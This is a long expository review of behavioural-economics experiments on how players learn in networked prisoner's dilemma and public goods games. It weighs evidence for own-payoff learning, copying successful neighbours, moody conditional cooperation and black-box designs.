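*Empirical properties and identification of adaptive learning models in behavioral game theory* (Xie, 2021) shows that adding the same constant to every payoff can also change what many learning models predict. For example, a player who chooses the action with the higher total payoff so far will cooperate after earning 16 from cooperating once and a total of 15 from defecting three times. If every payoff had been 20 units higher, the totals would be 36 and 75, and the player would defect.

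If a regression leaves out neighbours' actions, the coefficient on own payoff can pick up their effect, as the herder's equation shows. Including neighbours' actions helps only if the own-payoff measure contains something beyond the latest round's payoff, such as the comparison between past actions.

Most regressions also pool all players and estimate one set of coefficients. Wilcox (2006), in *Theories of Learning in Games and Heterogeneity Bias*, found that when people differ, pooling can severely bias comparisons towards reinforcement learning and against belief learning, in which players respond to what they expect others to do. For example, if some people habitually cooperate and others habitually defect, the habitual cooperators will have accumulated more payoffs from cooperation, and those payoffs could predict their next choice even if nobody learns anything. Neighbours' payoffs are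 less closely related to a player's own habits, so pooling may also exaggerate own-payoff learning relative to copying, although Wilcox's result does not cover that comparison.

Researchers often cluster standard errors to allow for correlation among choices by the same person, group or session. Frechette (2012), in *Session-effects in the laboratory*, warns that the standard remedies for such correlation are sometimes inadequate. *Clustering Standard Errors at the "Session" Level* reports that clustering by session can produce smaller standard errors than clustering by participant or group, and hence false positives. Clustering at the wrong level could therefore make a negligible neighbour-payoff coefficient look like evidence of imitation.

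### Recording what players look up

Choices alone may not contain enough information to identify a learning rule. Salmon (2001), in *An Evaluation of Econometric Models of Adaptive Learning*, generated artificial choices from known rules and found it hard to recover those rules with any of four statistical methods. Fudenberg and Levine (2009), in *Learning and equilibrium*, took this to mean that experimental data have little power to distinguish between learning models.

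Kovářík, Mengel and Romero (2018), in *Learning in network games*, therefore recorded what people looked at before they chose. Students in networks of eight played 20 rounds of an anti-coordination game, in which players usually do better by choosing something different from their neighbours. In each round, each player chose one of four actions and had to use it with every neighbour. Of the 442 students in the study, 240 played this game in treatments where they had to buy information after each round, even about their own payoff. Each request about past actions or payoffs cost just over one euro cent, and each one about the network's structure cost about 13 cents. The charges were meant to discourage idle curiosity. In a version with free information, people requested almost everything almost every time.

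Participants bought information on their own payoffs about 50% of the time in some treatments and 30% in others. They bought information on their neighbours' past actions 40% to 50% of the time, but on their neighbours' payoffs only 8% to 12% of the time.

Kovářík and colleagues then estimated what share of participants followed each of four rules: learning from one's own payoffs, copying the successful, best responding to the neighbours' last actions, and a forward-looking version of best response that anticipates how neighbours will respond. Their mixture model allows different people to follow different rules, which reduces the pooling problem. Fitting a separate model to each person would avoid pooling but needs far more data. Kovářík and colleagues report that Cabrales and García-Fontes found such estimates become reasonably precise only after about 500 rounds.

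Kovářík and colleagues fitted the model to both choices and information requests, and dropped any rule whose supposed followers rarely looked up the information needed to apply it. They also repeated the estimation with choices alone.

| Network | Information for sale | Own-payoff learners | Best responders | Copiers of the successful | Copiers, if only choices count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | Network, actions, payoffs | 57% | 43% | 0% | 8% |
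| Unequal numbers of neighbours | Network, actions, payoffs | 24% | 76% | 0% | 4% |
| Very unequal numbers | Network, actions, payoffs | 0% | 100% | 0% | 23% |
| Circle | Actions, payoffs | 51% | 49% | 0% | 20% |
| Unequal numbers of neighbours | Actions, payoffs | 31% | 69% | 0% | 53% |
| Very unequal numbers | Actions, payoffs | 19% | 81% | 0% | 50% |

Judging by choices alone, up to 53% of participants seemed to copy the successful, although few had looked at the payoffs they would have needed. The choice-only estimates gave reason to doubt the 53% figure, because the model could fit those people only by assuming that they picked an action at random 87% of the time. They seem to have been classified as copiers because no rule explained their choices well. Kovářík and colleagues expect this bias to be worse in games with two actions, such as the prisoner's dilemma, because different rules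 then predict the same choice more often.

The shares of the other types are less certain than the absence of copiers. In the three treatments that showed the network for free, supposed best responders looked up their neighbours' actions only 10% to 14% of the time, so that category may also contain people who followed no rule closely. The low demand for neighbours' payoffs doesn't depend on the model. The price doesn't seem to have changed how people played, since choices were similar in treatments that displayed everything for free.

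People with several neighbours were more likely to be own-payoff learners than people with only one. The shares were 41% and 23% when the network was visible, and 65% and 54% when it was not. Kovářík and colleagues suggest that people use simpler rules when there is more to keep track of. This makes it harder to compare players with different numbers of neighbours, because the number may affect which rule they use.

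The shares of best responders do not apply to a linear public goods game, where the best response is always to contribute nothing. The experiment also provides little evidence about herding. Players did not copy the successful even in a version where they gained by matching their neighbours, but Kovářík and colleagues included a conformist rule only in robustness checks. Herders and best responders both need to know their neighbours' actions but not their payoffs, so they cannot be distinguished by what they looked up.

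## Do other network experiments find that neighbours' payoffs matter?

Few players in the experiment by Kovářík and colleagues paid to see what their neighbours had earned. Most network experiments show neighbours' earnings for free, and in several of them researchers report that players react to this information. The best-known of these results comes from a game in which people who ignored payoffs would have behaved in much the same way. Better evidence comes from an experiment that hid neighbours' payoffs from some players.

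### Copying on a four-by-four grid

Traulsen and colleagues recruited 400 biology students in 2003 and 2004 and had them play in 25 groups of 16. Each group occupied a 4×4 grid whose edges wrapped around, so that everyone had four neighbours. In 15 groups the neighbours stayed the same for all 25 rounds. In the other 10, everyone moved to a random new position after each round.

The 240 students with fixed neighbours made 5,760 decisions after the first round. Traulsen and colleagues first counted how many of these fitted the rule of imitating the best earner, with the player's own action included in the comparison. At the start, 62% fitted the rule and 38% did not. The share that did not fit then fell by about 4% of its size each round, which leaves roughly 15% by the end.

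*A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (2026) still cites 62% as the share of choices that can be attributed to imitation, which is too high. With only two actions, someone choosing by coin toss will match the best earner half the time. Traulsen and colleagues allowed for this in their model by assuming that random choices match the best action as often as they miss it. On that assumption, 76% of the early choices were random and 24% were imitation. By the last round, about 30% were random and 70% were imitation.

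They then looked at the 4,315 decisions in which at least one neighbour had done the opposite of the player. Players switched more often when the best earner among those neighbours was further ahead of them. The fitted selection intensity was 1.20, with an error of 0.25. If payoffs are in euros, this means a player copies a neighbour who is 40 cents ahead 62% of the time and one who is 40 cents behind 38% of the time. Defectors were more reluctant to switch than cooperators.

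Players also switched when they had nobody to copy. Defectors whose four neighbours had all defected cooperated in the next round 25% of the time. Cooperators surrounded by cooperators defected 28% of the time, although this situation came up only 45 times. Traulsen and colleagues call this exploration and compare it to mutation in biology. They acknowledge that some of it may be deliberate. A cooperator with four cooperating neighbours earns €1.20 and would earn €1.60 by defecting, and players can notice this without seeing anyone else defect.

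They also saw a sign of herding, since players were most likely to cooperate when all four neighbours had just done so. But even then fewer than half cooperated, so most players were not simply following the majority.

### Defectors look like imitators

These payoffs make it hard to tell imitation from plain defection. A cooperator earns 30 cents for each cooperating neighbour, and a defector earns the same plus 40 cents. A defector therefore sees a cooperator who earns more only when exactly one neighbour cooperates and that neighbour's other three partners also cooperate. The neighbour then earns 90 cents and the defector 70. In every other case, a defector who imitates the best earner will defect again.

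Grujić, Röhl and colleagues (2012) reanalysed the data with this problem in mind in *Consistent Strategy Updating in Spatial and Non-Spatial Behavioral Experiments*. Over the whole game, players' choices matched the best earner's about 75% of the time, which was almost exactly how often players defected. If the best earner is a defector in 90% of rounds, a player who defects in a random 75% of rounds will match the best earner 70% of the time without looking at anyone else.

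To find out how much of the matching was coincidence, they kept each player's sequence of choices but shuffled the players around the grid 10,000 times. Players in a shuffled grid cannot have imitated their new neighbours, so any matches are accidental. The real data contained only slightly more matches than the shuffled data, though the difference was statistically significant both with fixed neighbours (p = 0.001) and with changing ones (p = 0.028).

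They also refitted the Fermi rule with exploration that declines over time, and estimated a selection intensity of 0.15 with fixed neighbours and 0.17 with changing ones. These values are probably far below 1.20 only because the units differ. The players' displays showed payoffs in tens of cents, and if the new fit used the same unit, the values correspond to 1.5 and 1.7 per euro.

In the new fit, payoffs have little influence early in the game. With fixed neighbours, the estimated chance of switching at the start stays between 45% and 55%, however large the payoff gap is. By the last round, it can range from about 15% to 85%, depending on the gap.

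### Moody conditional cooperation in three experiments

Grujić, Röhl and colleagues also fitted a rule that does not use payoffs, called moody conditional cooperation. After cooperating, players cooperated again about 20% of the time if none of their neighbours had cooperated and 55% of the time if all four had. After defecting, they cooperated 22% of the time if no neighbours had cooperated and 14% if all four had. The pattern was similar in the groups that changed neighbours every round. Players in those groups knew nothing about how their next neighbours had behaved, so they cannot merely have been repaying particular people.

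In *A comparative analysis of spatial Prisoner's Dilemma experiments* (2014), Grujić, Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues looked for the same pattern in three experiments that showed participants their neighbours' actions and payoffs. They name the experiments after cities, and "Plön" is the fixed-neighbour part of the experiment by Traulsen and colleagues.

| | Plön | Madrid | Zaragoza |
|---|---|---|---|
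| Players | 240, in 15 groups | 169, in one group | 625, in one group |
| Grid | 4×4 | 13×13 | 25×25 |
| Neighbours | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| Rounds | 25 | 47 | 52 |
| Both cooperate | 3 each | 7 each | 7 each |
| One defects | 4 for the defector, 0 for the cooperator | 10 for the defector, 0 for the cooperator | 10 for the defector, 0 for the cooperator |
| Both defect | 1 each | 0 each | 0 each |

In all three experiments, cooperation started at 55% to 70% and settled between 15% and 35%. All three also showed the moody pattern, in which people's response to their neighbours' cooperation was weak or slightly negative after they themselves had defected.

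When Grujić, Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues shuffled the players' positions, the response to neighbours disappeared, as it should if players had been reacting to them. But people who had just cooperated were still more likely to cooperate than people who had just defected. This difference does not depend on neighbours and could arise because some people cooperate more than others.

As evidence against imitation, the 2014 analysis reports that players' choices matched the best earner's 63% to 76% of the time, but matched about as often when the players were shuffled. The 2012 analysis had found significantly more matches than chance would produce in the same Plön data. It compared the overall rate of matching, while the 2014 analysis compared how matches were distributed across players and found any remaining imitation too small to affect the group. The two results are compatible if a little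 imitation took place.

The other part concerns the Fermi rule, which fitted well in Plön but poorly in Madrid and Zaragoza. Consider a cooperator in Plön with $n_C$ cooperating neighbours, and a defecting neighbour who has $m$ cooperating neighbours of their own. The defector's lead, in cents, is

$$\Delta\pi = 40 + 30\,(m - n_C).$$

Each additional cooperating neighbour lowers the lead by 30 cents. A moody conditional cooperator, who is less likely to defect when more neighbours cooperate, will therefore seem to respond to the payoff gap. If we hold $n_C$ fixed, the gap varies only with $m$, and so only with the neighbour's earnings.

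Grujić, Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues therefore split the Plön decisions by the number of cooperating neighbours. Within each group, they found no relationship between the payoff gap and the chance of switching. They also simulated moody conditional cooperators, who ignore payoffs, and most of the experimental results fell within the range of these simulations. Simulated players who followed the Fermi rule did not produce the moody pattern.

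This is good evidence that the original curve exaggerates the influence of neighbours' payoffs, but the split could have missed a modest effect. The Plön data include 1,524 decisions by cooperators with a defecting neighbour. If these were spread evenly over four values of $n_C$ and four of $m$, each combination would have about 95 decisions and a 99% margin of error of roughly 13 percentage points. With a selection intensity of 1.20 per euro, raising $m$ from 1 to 4 would increase the chance of switching by up to 26 points. That should be visible, but an effect half as large could easily be missed.

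### Hiding the neighbours' payoffs

Jelena Grujić and Tom Lenaerts's *Do people imitate when making decisions?* (2020) reports a more direct test, which varied what players could see. The 144 players, mostly students in Brussels, played 50 rounds on 4×4 grids, again with four neighbours each. Everybody saw their own earnings. In five sessions, 80 players also saw their neighbours' actions and earnings. In the other four, 64 players saw their neighbours' actions but not their earnings.

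Kirchkamp and Nagel had also compared two information conditions and found no difference. But Grujić and Lenaerts point out that both conditions included payoffs. One showed each neighbour's payoff, and the other showed the average payoffs of cooperating and of defecting neighbours, so players could copy the more successful action in either condition.

A cooperator in the new experiment earned 5 points per cooperating neighbour, and a defector earned the same plus 4 points. These payoffs made successful cooperators somewhat easier to find than in Plön, because a defector could see a higher-earning cooperator in three combinations of $n_C$ and the cooperator's own number of cooperating neighbours, instead of one. Defectors still earned more on average.

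Cooperation started at about 50% and fell to around 30% within ten rounds, whether payoffs were shown or hidden. The distribution of cooperation across players did not differ significantly between the two conditions (p = 0.60). But players responded more strongly to payoff gaps when payoffs were shown. In the model Grujić and Lenaerts fitted, the log odds of switching rose by 0.064 for each point of the neighbours' lead when payoffs were shown, and by 0.026 when they were hidden.

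These slopes imply that players who were 10 points behind switched 35% of the time when they could not see the gap and 44% when they could. Players who were 10 points ahead switched 24% of the time when they could not see the gap and 18% when they could. When people could see payoffs, they were more likely to leave an action that was doing badly and to keep one that was doing well.

Players whose neighbours' payoffs were hidden could not have been reacting to them, yet they switched more often when they had earned less than their neighbours. The likely reason, which the 2014 analysis identified, is that payoff gaps depend on how many neighbours cooperate. If such influences were equally strong in both conditions, they account for about two fifths of the slope with payoffs shown, and seeing the payoffs accounts for the rest.

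Some of the statistics overstate how certain the results are, because Grujić and Lenaerts count each decision as an independent observation. In one of their regressions, the odds of cooperating are 28% lower when payoffs are visible, and the standard error is small enough to make this look beyond doubt. But the comparison is between nine sessions, each with 800 decisions by people who influenced one another. A correlation of only about 0.01 between decisions in the same session would make the result insignificant. The difference between the two slopes is less affected by this problem, since payoff gaps vary from round to round within a session, but it is probably also less certain than it appears.

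Grujić and Lenaerts also caution that seeing a neighbour do better may provoke an emotional reaction instead of a decision to copy. This matters for psychology, but less for models of imitation, which require only that people switch towards the action that earns more. A bigger gap is that the switching regression leaves out the number of cooperating neighbours. Players who see more numbers on the screen might pay more attention to their neighbours, including their choices.

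### Why similar data give different answers

Researchers have concluded from the Plön data alone that people copy better earners, that they copy slightly more than chance would produce, and that they show no sign of copying. These conclusions differ largely because the researchers held different things fixed. Traulsen and colleagues plotted switching against the payoff gap without separating the gap's effect from that of neighbours' choices. The 2014 analysis removed the influence of neighbours' choices, while the Brussels experiment estimated it from players who saw no payoffs.

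Exploration also makes imitation and moody conditional cooperation harder to tell apart. If a defector surrounded by defectors cooperates, any imitation rule counts this as an error, because there was no cooperator to imitate. Moody conditional cooperation includes the same choice in its rule, with an estimated probability of 22%. A good fit for moody conditional cooperation is therefore weak evidence about why people switch when none of their neighbours has cooperated.

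Neighbours' payoffs seem to influence choices in these games, though less than the original imitation curve suggested. The Brussels result deserves more weight than the 2014 split because the researchers controlled who saw the payoffs, and the split had limited power to detect a small effect. More sessions would make the Brussels result more convincing.

### Showing earnings in public goods games on networks

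Public goods experiments on networks have mostly tested whether the shape of the network affects contributions. In *Cooperation and Contagion in Web-Based, Networked Public Goods Experiments*, Suri and Watts (2011) arranged groups of 24 people on five networks and found that the network's shape had no significant effect on average contributions.

Luke Boosey varied the information instead. In his experiment, described in *Essays on Information, Competition, and Cooperation* (Boosey, 2013), 72 people played in circles of six, with one neighbour on each side. In each round, each person divided 100 tokens between themselves and a local public good. Each token contributed paid 0.6 tokens to the giver and to each neighbour. (Boosey's poster on the experiment gives this return as 0.4.) Everyone played four games of 15 rounds.

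After each round, all players saw their own payoff and the total contribution in their neighbourhood. Depending on the condition, they also saw either the average payoff or the average contribution, in either the neighbourhood or the whole circle. Contributions fell from just over half of the tokens to about 20% in all four conditions. In *Conditional cooperation in network public goods experiments*, Boosey (2017) reports that players contributed significantly less when they saw average payoffs than when they saw average contributions. The earlier thesis described this difference as slight.

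Copying a successful neighbour cannot explain this directly, because nobody saw an individual neighbour's payoff. In the whole-circle conditions, the two averages even contain the same information. Each token contributed costs one token and returns 0.6 to three people, so

$$\text{average payoff} = 100 + 0.8 \times \text{average contribution}.$$

Anyone who knew the rules could work out the average contribution from the average payoff, and vice versa, so any difference in contributions between these two conditions must come from how the information was presented. Seeing an average payoff prompts players to check whether they are earning less than others, while seeing an average contribution prompts them to check whether they are giving their share.

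The classification on the poster lists 15 free-riders in the two payoff conditions combined and 15 in the two contribution conditions, which does not support the thesis's suggestion that payoff information may have produced more free-riders. Fewer people gave everything in the payoff conditions (21) than in the contribution conditions (29). Most of that gap came from the condition that showed the average payoff of the whole circle, where only five people gave everything.

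Boosey also found that low contributions spread more easily than high ones. In groups with one consistent free-rider, contributions fell faster among players who sat closer to that person, while one consistent full contributor only slowed the decline nearby. Boosey attributes this asymmetry to a self-serving bias in conditional cooperation. Copying successful neighbours would also produce it, since a free-rider earns more than the people next to them and a full contributor earns less. Herding alone would produce it only if people were more willing to follow a low contribution than a high one.

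In a much larger experiment, reported in *Inequality and Visibility of Wealth in Experimental Social Networks*, Nishi, Shirado and colleagues (2015) found that people cooperated less when they could see how rich their neighbours were. According to Zhu (2026), who reanalysed the data in *Decision time is associated with future cooperation and social rewiring decisions*, the experiment had 1,462 participants in 80 sessions of ten rounds, and wealth was visible in half the sessions. Cooperating cost 50 units per neighbour and gave each neighbour 100. Visible wealth reduced cooperation even when everyone had started with the same amount.

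This is strong evidence that people respond to information about their neighbours' earnings, but it does not separate copying from other responses. Participants saw their neighbours' accumulated wealth, including the starting endowment, rather than what each neighbour's last choice had earned. They could also break or form ties between rounds, so visible wealth may have affected cooperation by influencing whom they chose as partners.

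Ando, Nishi and Handcock (2025), in *Statistical Modeling of Networked Evolutionary Public Goods Games*, estimated that second effect. They had 120 people play in 20 groups of six, with wealth always visible, and modelled which pairs formed or kept a tie. Larger wealth differences made a pair less likely to form a tie (coefficient −1.084, standard error 0.542) or keep one (coefficient −1.099, standard error 0.469). The model uses the absolute difference, so we cannot tell from it whether people avoided richer or poorer partners. It also does not predict who cooperates, so it has no neighbour-payoff coefficient to compare with Kirchkamp and Nagel's.

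### Following the money between pools

When players can choose where to contribute, their choices show in more detail what they respond to. For *Freedom of choice adds value to public goods*, Shi, Romić and colleagues (2020) recruited 596 students in Kunming, China, to play 50 rounds on one of three networks. One network was a lattice, where each player belonged to five groups, one centred on themselves and one on each of their four neighbours. Each group had its own pool, which the experimenter multiplied by four and shared among the five members.

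Players who contributed always gave five units in total. In half of the set-ups the computer divided the units equally among the pools, and in the other half players could divide them as they liked. About 50% of players contributed when the division was fixed. When players could choose the division, more than 80% contributed from the first round, before they could have learned anything from payoffs.

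Shi and colleagues then related players' contributions to each pool to what that pool had paid them in the previous round. They report a slope of 0.53 on the lattice and 0.44 on the two other networks, which they take to mean that a player invests about one more unit in a pool for every two extra points it returned. The lattice estimate uses about 24,000 observations, but these come from only 98 players in two sessions. Past payoffs account for 8% of the variation in contributions ($R^2 = 0.08$).

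The published slope may be wrong. The line has an intercept of 1.80, so it predicts a contribution of at least 1.80 to any pool that paid something. But players had only five units for five pools, so the average contribution to a pool cannot exceed 1. The numbers would make sense if the line predicted payoffs from contributions instead. If 75% of players contribute, a pool pays each member an average of 2.25 units net of their own contribution, and the line read this way gives 2.20. The slope in the intended direction would then be $0.08/0.53$, or about 0.15. An unreported change of units could also explain the mismatch. The relationship is positive in either case, but the one-for-two rule may not hold.

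Players gave more to pools that had paid them more, which looks like own-payoff learning. But they had no financial reason to do so, because every pool on the lattice returns the same 0.8 units to the giver for each unit contributed. Players may have mistaken a pool's high payoff for a high return on their own money, which is the kind of error that simple reinforcement produces.

Players may also have been rewarding generous groups. A pool pays well when its members give a lot, and a conditional cooperator would send money there because they gave. Shi and colleagues found that players' decisions to contribute at all followed their neighbours' in this way. With free choice, 50% to 60% of players contributed after a round in which none of their neighbours had, and around 80% did after all four had. Habit could also be part of the explanation, if a pool's payoff includes the player's own money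 coming back.

The regression has no term for neighbours' payoffs, so it cannot show whether own payoffs matter more than theirs. Adding the other members' contributions would not separate learning from reciprocity either, because of the same collinearity as in a single group.

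## What happens in public goods games when payoff information is shown alone or hidden?

In an ordinary public goods game, a player's payoff depends on what the others gave, so conditional cooperation can look like own-payoff learning in a regression. Researchers can avoid this by showing players only their own earnings and not telling them that other people are involved, because players who then react to their earnings cannot be following anyone else.

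### A public goods game in disguise

Researchers call this design a black box. *Learning in a black box* (Nax, Burton-Chellew and colleagues, 2016) analysed 18,880 choices by 236 people, which Burton-Chellew and West had first reported in 2013. In each round, players received 40 virtual coins and chose how many to keep and how many to put into a "black box". The instructions described the box as a mathematical function with a random component that might return more or fewer coins than a player put in, or return some to a player who put in none. After each round, players saw only what they had earned.

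The box was actually a common pot. The computer put the players into new groups of four every round, and the apparent randomness came from the other three players' contributions. The instructions did not mention this, but they did not rule it out. In *The Black Box as a Control for Payoff-Based Learning in Economic Games* (2022), Burton-Chellew and West acknowledge that some reviewers may have ethical concerns about players unknowingly affecting one another's earnings, but they do not consider the omission deceptive.

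Every participant played two black-box games of 20 rounds, one with a marginal per capita return of 0.4, where contributing nothing earned the most, and one with a return of 1.6, where contributing everything did. They also played two ordinary games with the same returns, in which they knew the rules. Some saw what their groupmates had contributed (the standard treatment), while others also saw what everyone in the group had earned (the enhanced treatment).

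When contributing nothing paid best, average contributions fell in almost the same way in the black box and standard treatments, from 40–50% to around 15%. In both, about 4% of players still contributed everything in the last round.

The main objection to black-box evidence is that it shows only that people can learn from their payoffs when they have no other information. People who understand the game might reduce their contributions for other reasons and produce the same average curve by coincidence. Burton-Chellew and West accept that the similarity does not prove that ordinary players learn from their payoffs, but they argue that it makes payoff learning the default explanation, which researchers should reject only if information about other people changes behaviour. To test this further, researchers have to look at how individual players adjust their contributions.

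### Directional learning, step by step

Nax and Perc model a kind of own-payoff learning called directional learning, in which players keep moving in a direction that raised their payoff and reverse after a loss.

Suppose a player in the low-return game changes their contribution in steps of 5 coins. If the player contributes $c$ and the other three contribute a total of $S$, the player earns $40 - 0.6c + 0.4S$.

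| Round | Player puts in | Others put in | Player earns | What the rule implies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 60 | 52 | (Player tries putting in more) |
| 2 | 25 | 60 | 49 | Earned less, so turn back |
| 3 | 20 | 60 | 52 | Earned more, so keep cutting |
| 4 | 15 | 45 | 49 | Earned less, so turn back |
| 5 | 20 | 55 | 50 | Earned more, so keep raising |
| 6 | 25 | 55 | 47 | Earned less, so turn back |
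| 7 | 20 | 55 | 50 | Earned more, so keep cutting |

The player draws the wrong conclusion in round 4. Contributing 5 fewer coins saved the player 3, but the others put in 15 fewer, which cost the player 6. Round 5 then seems to confirm that conclusion. If the others had kept putting in 60, the player would have reached a contribution of zero by round 7 and stayed there.

How often directional learning misleads a player depends on how much the others' contributions vary. If the other three contribute random amounts between 0 and 40 coins, a player who contributes 10 fewer coins will see their payoff rise about 70% of the time. Directional learning should therefore reduce contributions gradually and unevenly, as happens in most experiments.

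If three of the four players happen to put in 10 more coins in the same round, each gets 12 coins back, so all three learn to keep raising their contributions. In Nax and Perc's simulations, such coincidences keep contributions well above zero only if players adjust in large steps.

### Five patterns in black-box play

Nax and colleagues looked for five patterns that models of payoff learning predict, rather than fitting a complete model. Their main analysis covers 4,960 choices by people who played the black box before any other game and so had no reason to think of it as a public goods game.

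| In the black box | After the payoff rose or stayed the same | After the payoff fell |
|---|---|---|
| Players who put in the same number again | 33% | 23% |
| Average size of a change | 9.2 coins | 11.4 coins |
| Standard deviation of changes | 13.6 coins | 15.6 coins |
| Players who returned to their old number after trying a new one | 8% | 21% |
| Average next change after raising | −1.6 coins | −6.5 coins |
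| Average next change after cutting | +2.5 coins | +5.5 coins |

The first four rows describe how people search. After a loss, players were less likely to keep the same number, and they made larger and more variable changes. They were also quicker to abandon a new number and return to the old one. Some of these ideas come from biology. Bees, for example, search nearby while nectar is plentiful and fly far away when it runs low.

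Nax and colleagues also looked at players who had contributed the same amount twice in a row. Any change in these players' payoffs must have come from the rest of the group, yet they were 13% more likely to change their contribution after a fall than after a rise.

The last two rows of the table measure directional learning, and they support a weaker rule than the one in the numerical example. On average, players made a small cut after a successful increase and a small increase after a successful cut, rather than continuing in the same direction. The evidence for directional learning is that they reversed more strongly after a loss, by 4.9 coins more after an increase and 3.0 coins more after a cut.

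Random choices alone would produce a little of that difference. In the low-return game, a big increase is especially likely to lower the payoff, and it also leaves more room for a decrease in the next round. The high-return game has the opposite bias, but it is weaker because the payoffs are noisier. If players picked each number from 0 to 40 with equal probability, the two games combined would show a difference of about 1 coin after an increase, so most of the observed 4.9 must come from something else.

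### Do the patterns survive when players know the rules?

Nax and colleagues repeated the analysis for people who played the black box after an ordinary game, and for people in the standard and enhanced treatments. The table gives the coefficients from these regressions, which control for differences between players, groups and rounds.

| Effect on the next choice | Black box first | Black box after an ordinary game | Standard and enhanced |
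|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff fell: repeating the same number | −0.52 | −0.45 | −0.34 |
| Payoff fell: size of change, in coins | +2.28 | +2.09 | +1.36 |
| Payoff fell: returning to the old number | +0.72 | +0.82 | +0.60 |
| Payoff did not fall after an increase: next change, in coins | +4.53 | +5.24 | +3.98 |
| Payoff did not fall after a cut: next change, in coins | −3.07 | −2.41 | −0.50 |

Most of the effects persisted when players had full information, though they were usually smaller. Changes in contributions also remained more variable after a loss. Nax and colleagues conclude that all five patterns persist, but half of the directional rule did not. Players who had cut their contribution behaved much the same in the next round whether or not the cut had raised their payoff, and the estimate of −0.50 is too small to distinguish from zero.

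Conditional cooperation could explain why only one half of the rule survived. A player's payoff often rises because groupmates gave more, which encourages a conditional cooperator to give more. When an increase in contribution was followed by a higher payoff, own-payoff learning and conditional cooperation both push the next contribution up. When a cut was followed by a higher payoff, learning pushes the contribution down further and conditional cooperation pushes it up, so the two partly cancel. If each influence were equally strong in both situations, effects of about 2.2 coins from learning and 1.7 coins from conditional cooperation would reproduce the two estimates. The same kind of mixture could produce moody conditional cooperation on a network.

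The full-information results only partly answer the objection. They show that people who know the rules respond to payoffs in much the same way as people who know nothing about them, but most of the patterns that persist under full information could also include reactions to groupmates.

Players can also know the rules without understanding them. When the return was 1.6, both selfish and generous players should have given everything. Some learned to do this, but others did not, even though they knew the rules. Nax and colleagues suggest that these players may not have fully understood the game or may have disliked earning less than their groupmates. Both explanations are possible, because someone who gives everything still earns less than a groupmate who gives nothing.

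### Own income, others' income or conditional cooperation?

*Payoff-based learning explains the decline in cooperation in public goods games* (Burton-Chellew, Nax and West, 2015) compares how well different rules explain individual choices in the black-box, standard and enhanced treatments. In one rule, players learn to increase their own income. In another, they may also care about their groupmates' income, and in a third, they are conditional cooperators.

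These rules can lead to different choices after the same round. Suppose a player in the low-return game raises their contribution from 10 coins to 20, while the other three give 20 each in both rounds. The player's income falls from 58 to 52, and the others gain 12 coins between them. Someone who learns from their own income should go back towards 10. Someone who values a coin for a groupmate at more than half a coin of their own should keep raising. A conditional cooperator who wants to match the average has now done so and should stay at 20.

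Learning from one's own income explained people's choices best overall, and it had a significant effect in all three treatments. In the black box treatment, players knew nothing about anyone else, so they couldn't respond to others' contributions or payoffs. In the standard treatment, players also responded to their groupmates' contributions, as conditional cooperators would. This response disappeared in the enhanced treatment, where players could also see their groupmates' payoffs.

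The loss of conditional cooperation in the enhanced treatment is hard to reconcile with the idea that players want to treat their groupmates fairly. The payoffs shown in that treatment contain no new information for anyone who understands the game, and seeing them should have made it easier for players who cared about equal outcomes to judge whether outcomes were equal. Burton-Chellew, Nax and West also found that if players cared about their groupmates' income at all, they were more inclined to reduce it than to increase it.

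This could also be a sign that players copied the highest earner. Of the three treatments, only the enhanced one showed players what others had earned, and the highest earner in a group is always the lowest contributor. A player who wants to reduce others' income and a player who copies the highest earner will therefore both give less. Copying could also hide conditional cooperation. When most groupmates are generous, a conditional cooperator gives more, while a player who copies the highest earner gives as little as the least generous member. A player who did some of both might show no clear response to the average contribution.

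In the low-return game, contributions were lower in the enhanced treatment than in the standard one, as we would also expect if people copied successful players. The 2015 analysis is therefore strong evidence that people learn from their own payoffs, but weaker evidence that they ignore the success of others.

### Payoffs without contributions, and contributions without payoffs

Burton-Chellew and Guérin tested the effect of payoff information more directly by randomly assigning it in an ordinary game. Their 616 participants in Lausanne played nine rounds in fixed groups of four. The instructions and payoffs came from Fischbacher and Gächter, and players had to answer questions about them before starting. Everyone therefore knew the rules, at least in principle, and only the feedback differed.

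| Feedback after each round | Groups | Change in contributions per round | Groups with a significant decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | about −1.0 points | 24% |
| Groupmates' contributions | 53 | −1.9 points | 36% |
| Own payoff | 40 | −3.6 points | 70% |
| Both | 40 | about −3.4 points | 65% |

Players who saw only their own payoffs gave 49% of their endowment at the start and 18% at the end, while players who saw only contributions went from 47% to 29%. Giving fell 1.7 percentage points a round faster in the first group (95% confidence interval 0.6 to 2.7).

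The comparison between the second and fourth rows is more informative. Showing payoffs to players who already saw their groupmates' contributions sped up the decline by 1.5 points a round (0.4 to 2.5). These players could have calculated their own payoffs, so the display should have made no difference to anyone who understood the game and did the arithmetic. Showing contributions to players who already saw their own payoffs changed the rate by only 0.2 points.

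Burton-Chellew and Guérin call the effect of information about contributions negligible, which is too strong for the comparison with players who received no feedback. Contributions fell 0.9 points a round faster when players saw what groupmates gave. That difference is not significant, but its confidence interval runs from 2.2 points faster to 0.5 points slower, which includes effects larger than the 1.7 points by which the effect of payoff information exceeded that of social information. With only 21 groups in the no-feedback treatment, the experiment could not rule out a moderate amount of conditional cooperation.

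This experiment is a better answer to the black-box objection than the regressions are, because its players had read the rules of an ordinary public goods game and still behaved differently when they saw their payoffs. Defenders of conditional cooperation could reply that seeing their earnings makes people think about money without teaching them anything. Boosey's results support this reply, since players gave less when they saw average payoffs than when they saw the equivalent average contributions.

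A test with computers counts against that reply. Before and after the main game, participants played one round with three computerised groupmates that chose at random and could not benefit, so contributing only lost the participant money. Even so, 82% contributed something in the first test, and the average contribution was 41%. By the second test, the average had fallen to between 27% and 35%, depending on the treatment, and it had fallen most among people who had seen their payoffs. These people seem to have learned that contributing costs them money, which they could apply even when nobody else was involved.

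People also learned this without feedback. Those who had received none reduced their contributions to the computers by 9 percentage points. They may have used the time to think or to reread the instructions, which stayed available throughout.

After the games, Burton-Chellew and Guérin asked whether a player who wants to maximise earnings in a single round should take account of what the others contribute. Only 25% gave the correct answer, which is no. Yet about half of those who answered correctly had just given money to the computers in the second test. Either fewer people understood the game than answered correctly, or some people give for reasons unrelated to their groupmates' welfare. When asked why they had played as they did with humans, 54% chose making as much money as possible for themselves and 28% chose avoiding unequal outcomes.

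No participant saw a groupmate's earnings, so the experiment cannot compare own-payoff learning with copying successful groupmates. In 40 of the 93 groups that received information about contributions, players saw what each groupmate gave and could have worked out who earned most. Players in the other 53 saw only the group average, so they could not have worked this out.

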